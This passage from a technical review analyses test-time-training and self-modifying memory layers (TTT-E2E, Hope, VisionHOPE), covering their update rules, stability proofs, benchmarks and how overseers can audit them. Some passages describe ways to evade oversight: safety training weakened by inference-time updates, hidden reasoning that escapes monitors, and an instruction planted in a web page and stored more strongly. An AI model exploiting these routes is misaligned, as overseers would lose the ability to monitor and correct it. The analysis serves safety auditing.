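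Ouyang and colleagues ran In-Place TTT with their own shorter training and found that it lowered RULER scores in all four models. This contradicts Feng and colleagues' results less directly than it seems to, because they compared their models with others that had received the same extra training. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the extra training alone lowered the scores of three of the four models.

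### What the inner losses tell an overseer

| | TTT-E2E | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | whole MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | last MLP matrix in every sixth layer | last MLP matrix in six or seven layers |
| Target | the actual next token | a learned mix of nearby vectors | a learned projection of the next hidden vector |
| When the weights change in use | every 1,000 tokens | after every chunk | once, before the answer |
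| Exact share of a layer's output for each token | no | yes | no |

(TTT-NTP misses the last test because its regression subtracts the pretrained matrix's own predictions, so the result also depends on W₀. An engineer can still remove a token within one layer by subtracting it from the sums that define the regression and solving again, as in MesaNet.)

TTT-E2E has the easiest inner loss to interpret. Its targets are the tokens in the log, so an auditor can see what the model was being trained to predict without decoding a learned matrix. In any model and at any point in the text, a loss of 0.69 on a token means the model gave that token a probability of one half. Because the text fixes the targets, outer training also can't cancel a reversed inner loss, as it could in LaCT by flipping the sign of the learned values.

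A lower loss also means that the model does better at the task developers judge it on. Tandon and colleagues compared inner losses in a 760-million-parameter model, changing nothing else. The baseline had a prediction loss of 2.827. Inner updates with a learned key-value target reduced it to 2.819, and updates on next-token prediction, which is easier to interpret, reduced it to 2.806.

The other two methods compare vectors inside a layer, and the model learns how to produce the target during outer training, so the word "prediction" in their names can mislead. An operator who logs these losses won't know what a value of 3 means without studying the learned matrices.

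Even the plain loss measures only the probability of the words in the text, but the update changes the probabilities of many other words too. An overseer could check some of these effects by saving the weights after each batch and asking every saved copy the same short questions.

Sheffield and colleagues' concerns about hidden reasoning also apply more to TTT-E2E than to Sun and colleagues' layers. Its gradient runs from the model's output back through the last quarter of the blocks, so information from the top of the network can influence lower blocks when the next batch arrives. Outer training optimizes these updates to be more useful. But the updates are rare, about 100 in a text of 100,000 tokens, and the gradient never reaches the lower three quarters of the network.

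### Changes to knowledge and behaviour

A next-token update makes the model more likely to produce text like the text it has just processed. If a user pastes in a long, rude email thread, the update makes rude phrasing more likely, even in replies unrelated to the thread. Ordinary attention can have a similar effect while the thread is in its window. In TTT-E2E, the effect can continue after the thread leaves the window, and the update changes weights that also hold what the model learned in outer training.

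Goel (2026) notes in *Learning to Stay Safe* that fine-tuning a model after its main training can weaken its safety behaviour, even when the data are harmless. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* reports that changing a language model's weights at inference can also weaken its safety training. That finding concerns adapting a whole model, not the memory layers in the earlier cases.

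Nobody appears to have tested whether the same happens with TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT or TTT-NTP. All three papers used base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Goel's method, which estimates the safety risk during fine-tuning and restricts the updates accordingly, preserved safe behaviour in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A developer could try something similar in an inner loop, but the check would have to be fast enough to run during a conversation.

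The evidence on general knowledge is also limited. Feng and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that In-Place TTT made little difference on common-sense and knowledge tests. With full attention, for example, it raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 36.4 to 37.4 and lowered the score on a set of hard science questions from 33.2 to 32.3. Most of these questions are shorter than a chunk, so the weights had probably changed little or not at all when the model answered.

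Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with the originals on similar tests, and the average scores changed by less than one point. The largest drop was on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, where Mistral-7B fell from 72.9 to 69.1. They describe the comparison as a test of the trained model, so it measures the effect of outer training more than that of a write. Tandon and colleagues measured prediction, retrieval and long generation, but didn't test whether the "safe" MLPs protect the model's knowledge. A more useful experiment would give a model a long document, let it update its weights, and then ask it about unrelated subjects.

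All three methods start each text from the same weights. In-Place TTT resets W at document boundaries so that information from one text can't leak into the next, and TTT-NTP restores it after every answer. TTT-E2E also begins every sequence from W₀, but Tandon and colleagues point out that people "do not constantly reset their minds" and cite a robotics study in which adaptation helped much more without resets. If an operator skipped the resets, the model's ordinary weights, and not just a separate memory, would keep changing from one conversation to the next.

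TTT-E2E can also train on text it generates. Once the model has generated enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them, so a mistake in its answer can be trained into its weights. Tandon and colleagues had the model continue book extracts for 8,000 tokens. A separate language model assigned these continuations a lower loss than those from a model with full attention, and the researchers judged about 20 samples reasonable. They also propose letting the model train on its own filtered or rephrased version of what it has read. The inner loss would still measure next-token prediction, but the model would write some of the targets itself.

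## Hope and VisionHOPE: memories that produce their own targets and step sizes

When a TTT-E2E model trains on text it has generated, an overseer can at least read the text. In a self-modifying memory layer, the targets are vectors, and each memory computes a new one for itself at every token. Other memories in the same layer compute the keys, values and step sizes, and all of these memories change as the layer processes its input. Outer training therefore determines the whole inner loss at the start of a text, but only part of it later.

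The idea dates from the early 1990s, when Schmidhuber described networks that rewrite their own weights. Irie, Schlag and colleagues combined his proposal with the delta rule in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022). In their layer, one matrix computes the output, key, query and step sizes for each token and then updates itself. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses this layer in place of a transformer's attention, notes that outer training determines only the layer's starting matrix. The 2022 paper relates such networks to "recursive self-improvement", but its experiments covered only learning from a few examples and playing automatically generated games.

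### From gradient descent to self-modifying Titans

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, argue that ordinary gradient descent already has some of this character. For a linear layer with input x and output y, one step of training is

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + η uₜxₜᵀ, where uₜ = −∇ᵧℓ(Wₜ; xₜ)

This resembles linear attention with x as the key and u as the value, except that u depends on the current weights, as DeltaNet's writes do. The layer therefore partly produces its own values, which is why Behrouz and colleagues reject the view that gradient descent is just linear attention on gradients.

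In DeltaNet, though, the target still comes from outside the memory. Self-modifying Titans changes this in two stages. The original Titans computes its keys, values, step sizes and forgetting gates with matrices that stay fixed after outer training. The first stage replaces each matrix with a memory that updates as the layer processes text. Behrouz and colleagues point out that with fixed matrices, a word in the lowest layer gets the same key whatever the text is about. With a key memory that updates, the key can vary with the text even in that layer.

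In the second stage, the layer computes a value v for the token, and each memory M converts v into its own target, M(v). Each memory is a small two-layer network. Only the matrix that computes the query stays fixed, and outer training still sets the starting weights of every memory.

Hope is a language-model architecture that places this layer before a chain of MLPs, which Behrouz and colleagues call a Continuum Memory System. The MLPs update at different intervals. For language, they train on next-token prediction, as in TTT-E2E. An overseer can therefore read the MLPs' inner loss easily, while the inner loss of the layer before them keeps changing.

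### The five memories in VisionHOPE

*VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the self-modifying layer to image recognition and leaves out the chain of MLPs. It also replaces the two-layer networks with matrices, which makes the updates simple enough to follow exactly.

The layer has five memories. One stores content, and the others produce the key k, the value v, the step size η and the retention α, which is the fraction of the old memory to keep. For each image patch, the layer computes these four quantities from the patch and the current memories. It then updates every memory M in the same way:

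M′ = M(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η(Mk − Mv)kᵀ

The last bracket is the error under a squared-error loss, where Mk is the memory's output for the key and Mv is the target it has made. The term with kkᵀ subtracts Mk a second time, so the update doesn't simply minimise the squared error. With a fixed target, a key of length 1 and no decay, the output would settle at half the target. The extra term comes from a variant of gradient descent that Behrouz and colleagues call Delta Gradient Descent, which they designed for inputs that resemble one another, such as neighbouring words.

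| Part of the layer | Set by | Changes within an image? |
|---|---|---|
| Content, keys, values, step sizes, retention | the memories and the image | yes |
| Each memory's target | that memory and the value | yes |
| Query matrix | outer training | no |
| Starting memories | outer training | no, and every image begins from them |
| Squared error, update rule and step-size limits | the designers | no |

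The layer scans each image in four directions, with a separate set of memories for each. Within a row or column, it computes all the keys, values, step sizes and targets from the memories as they were at the start of that row or column, so in a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the rules for learning can change 13 times during each scan.

### How the feedback can run away

Writing δ for k − v turns the update into a single multiplication:

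M′ = M(αI − η(k + δ)kᵀ)

The bracket is called the *transition*. It multiplies all five memories, including the one that will produce the next value.

Suppose every memory holds a single number and the layer processes the same patch repeatedly. The key stays at 1 because the layer normalises it, and the first value is 3. For simplicity, the memories update after every patch, with a step size of 0.1 and no decay. Then δ is −2, k + δ is −1, and the transition multiplies every memory by 1.1. This includes the value memory, so the patch's next value is 3.3 and the next transition is 1.13. After nine repetitions the value is about 428, and after ten it is over 18,000. A delta-rule memory with a fixed target of 3 would have settled near 3.

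Peng and colleagues show that a transition must expand the memory in some direction whenever

η‖k‖‖k + δ‖ > 1 + α

Suppose the key has length 1, the value is −k and α is 0.9. Then δ = 2k and k + δ = 3k, so the condition becomes 3η > 1.9, or η above about 0.63. With η = 0.7, the transition multiplies the memory's content along k by 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2, which reverses its sign and enlarges it by a fifth. Smaller steps can also cause growth if the value points the same way as the key, as with the repeated patch.

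### The cap, the clamp and the proof

VisionHOPE prevents growth with two limits on the step size. The first is a cap on how much the memory's own target can contribute. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the limit is

L = (1 − α)/‖δ‖

and the layer replaces η with L(1 − exp(−η/L)). In the example, L = 0.1/2 = 0.05. A proposed step of 0.01 becomes about 0.009, while a proposed step of 0.7 becomes almost exactly 0.05. With that step, the memory's content along k shrinks to 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 of its size instead of growing.

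The second limit, the spectral clamp, keeps the step size at or below 2α/‖k‖². Here that bound is 1.8, so the clamp has no effect. It matters mainly when retention is close to zero. If α were 0.01, the clamp would limit the step to 0.02.

To prove that the memory can't grow, Peng and colleagues split the transition into two parts:

A = αI − ηkkᵀ and B = −ηδkᵀ

The clamp keeps A from multiplying the size of anything by more than α. The cap keeps the corresponding factor for B below 1 − α. The two limits add up to 1, so no token can increase the overall size of any memory.

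The proof also covers updates that use the memory from the start of a row. Suppose a row has two patches, each with α = 0.9. At most 0.81 of the starting memory's size survives both decays. The first patch can contribute up to 0.1, which the second patch's decay shrinks to 0.09, and the second patch can contribute another 0.1. The limits of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.1 again add up to 1.

This guarantee restricts what the layer can learn. If α rises to 0.99 while ‖δ‖ stays at 2, the limit falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The layer therefore can't both keep almost all of its memory and take a large step towards a very different target.

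### How much the self-modification helped

Peng and colleagues tested versions of a 22-million-parameter model on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 82.3% |
| Key and value memories fixed within each image | 81.9% |
| Step-size and retention memories fixed | 82.0% |
| All four fixed | 81.7% |
| No second subtraction of Mk | 81.9% |
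| No cap | training failed |
| Abrupt cap instead of a smooth one | 81.8% |
| No clamp | 82.3% |

The cap is essential because without it the calculations broke down early in training. The clamp changed only 0.0044% of the steps in the complete model, which probably explains why removing it didn't affect accuracy, but the proof still depends on the clamp.

Holding all four memories that control learning fixed lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Some of that drop could be chance, since the ascent and descent versions of ViTTT, which should be equivalent, differed by 0.27 points. The content memory still produced its own target in the fixed version, so the experiment doesn't show what self-made targets contribute. But it suggests that a developer of image models could keep the rules for learning fixed within each image and lose little accuracy.

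Updating the rules after every patch instead of every row helped even less. The per-patch version reached 82.4%, but the per-row version ran 2.86 times as fast.

In the version with the abrupt cap, 49.68% of the proposed steps were above the limit, so a log of the step-size memory's output could be misleading. An operator should instead record the steps that the layer actually took. Peng and colleagues mapped these steps in the last block of the model and found that the larger ones often coincided with prominent objects. They judged this by eye from a small selection of images, but it suggests that people can interpret some of what controls the learning.

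### Hope's results on language

VisionHOPE's results concern images, and its proof covers only matrix memories, not the two-layer networks in Hope, whose original update Peng and colleagues describe as unconstrained.

Behrouz and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
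| Transformer | 17.92 | 17.73 | 53.38% |
| DeltaNet | 18.62 | 17.10 | 51.39% |
| Titans | 15.60 | 11.41 | 56.82% |
| Hope | 14.39 | 10.08 | 58.04% |

Hope did best on all three measures, but it improved less on finding specific facts. When models had to find a number in a text of 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 78.2%, Titans 75.4% and a transformer 94.2%. When they had to tell several similar entries apart, they scored 14.8%, 8.2% and 61.4% respectively.

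The component tests don't show that self-modification caused Hope's improvement over Titans. The complete Hope had a perplexity of 12.24 in these tests, which matches the average of its two perplexities in the table. The same average for Titans is about 13.5. Removing the self-modifying key memory raised Hope's perplexity to 13.77, eliminating its advantage over Titans. But removing momentum raised it to 13.58 and removing weight decay to 13.71, so the parts appear to depend on one another. Removing the chain of MLPs raised it to 13.04.

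Other tests give more direct evidence of the value of the self-modifying layer. Behrouz and colleagues asked models to recognise strings that follow simple rules, such as containing an even number of ones, which requires updating a running state with each symbol. Hope scored 100% on every task, as did the self-referential matrix of 2022. DeltaNet scored 98.2% on one group of even-number strings and 10.1% on another, and failed completely on two related tasks. The same ability could let a model carry out more steps of reasoning without writing them down, which worries Sheffield and colleagues.

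The paper's experiments on learning new languages and new categories of text used Hope-Attention, a version of Hope with ordinary attention in place of the self-modifying layer. Their results are therefore evidence about the chain of MLPs, not about memories that make their own targets.

### What an auditor can establish before deployment

In VisionHOPE, the same input vector can have one target in the first row and another in the tenth, whereas in TTT-Linear it always has the same target. An auditor can still write down VisionHOPE's full procedure, because the starting memories and the update rule are fixed. But predicting what the layer will learn from a patch requires running it on everything before that patch.

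In the higher layers of any stacked model, a word's key and target already depend on earlier text. Self-modification makes this true in the lowest layer too, and adds a second way for earlier text to have an effect, through the memories that control learning.

Through this second route, a harmless-looking passage might change the step-size memory so that the layer stores an instruction planted in the next web page more strongly than usual. An investigator who tested only that page would miss the effect. Evaluators could look for it by placing the same page after many different texts and comparing the step sizes and targets each time. No published study appears to have done this with Hope.

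The inner loss is also less useful for monitoring. It measures how much the memory's outputs for the key and the value differ. Halving a matrix memory would therefore cut the loss to a quarter for the same key and value, even though the layer had learned nothing. Because VisionHOPE's memories can only keep their size or shrink, a falling loss may just reflect fading content.

Since the step-size memory can't grow, an auditor who knows its starting size and the maximum length of the input vectors can calculate the possible range of proposed steps. If the memory starts at size 2 and the inputs are no longer than 1, VisionHOPE's formula gives a range of about 0.003 to 0.053. The same method gives a range for retention. The image still determines which steps the layer takes within these ranges.

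The bound doesn't limit what the memory stores, so two images could leave memories of equal size that send the next patch to different addresses. It also doesn't guarantee that similar images produce similar memories. VisionHOPE's normalisation rescales keys of 0.01 and −0.01 to about 0.995 and −0.995, so a slight change in the image can reverse an address.

The bound also can't prevent a sudden loss of content. If low-retention patches shrink the memories to 5% of their earlier size by the end of a row, no later patch in that scan can restore them to full size. An adversarial patch might be able to suppress part of a layer this way. Knowing the range of possible retention values would help an auditor judge how likely that is.

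Attribution is also less clear. Apart from the decay, each write in VisionHOPE is a transformed copy of what the memory already holds, so a later patch's contribution contains traces of earlier ones. The memory therefore can't be divided exactly into one term per token, as DeltaNet's can. Removing a patch also changes the keys, values and steps in later rows, so an engineer needs the layer's original inputs, not just its logged keys and values, to rerun the layer without that patch.

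Replay still works, and VisionHOPE reduces how much must be saved for it. Every transition multiplies all five memories alike, so each memory equals its starting version multiplied by the same matrix. In the published models, this matrix is 16 by 16 for each head and scan direction. An investigator can save its 256 numbers instead of the 800 in the five memories, then reconstruct all five from the frozen starting values. This shortcut doesn't apply to Hope's nonlinear memories.

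Resetting the memory matters more in these designs than in the earlier ones. VisionHOPE starts every image from the same memories, but Behrouz and colleagues want future models to learn continually, with no clear boundary between training and use. If an operator saved a self-modifying memory after one conversation and loaded it for the next, the model would keep both the stored content and the rules for what to store next.
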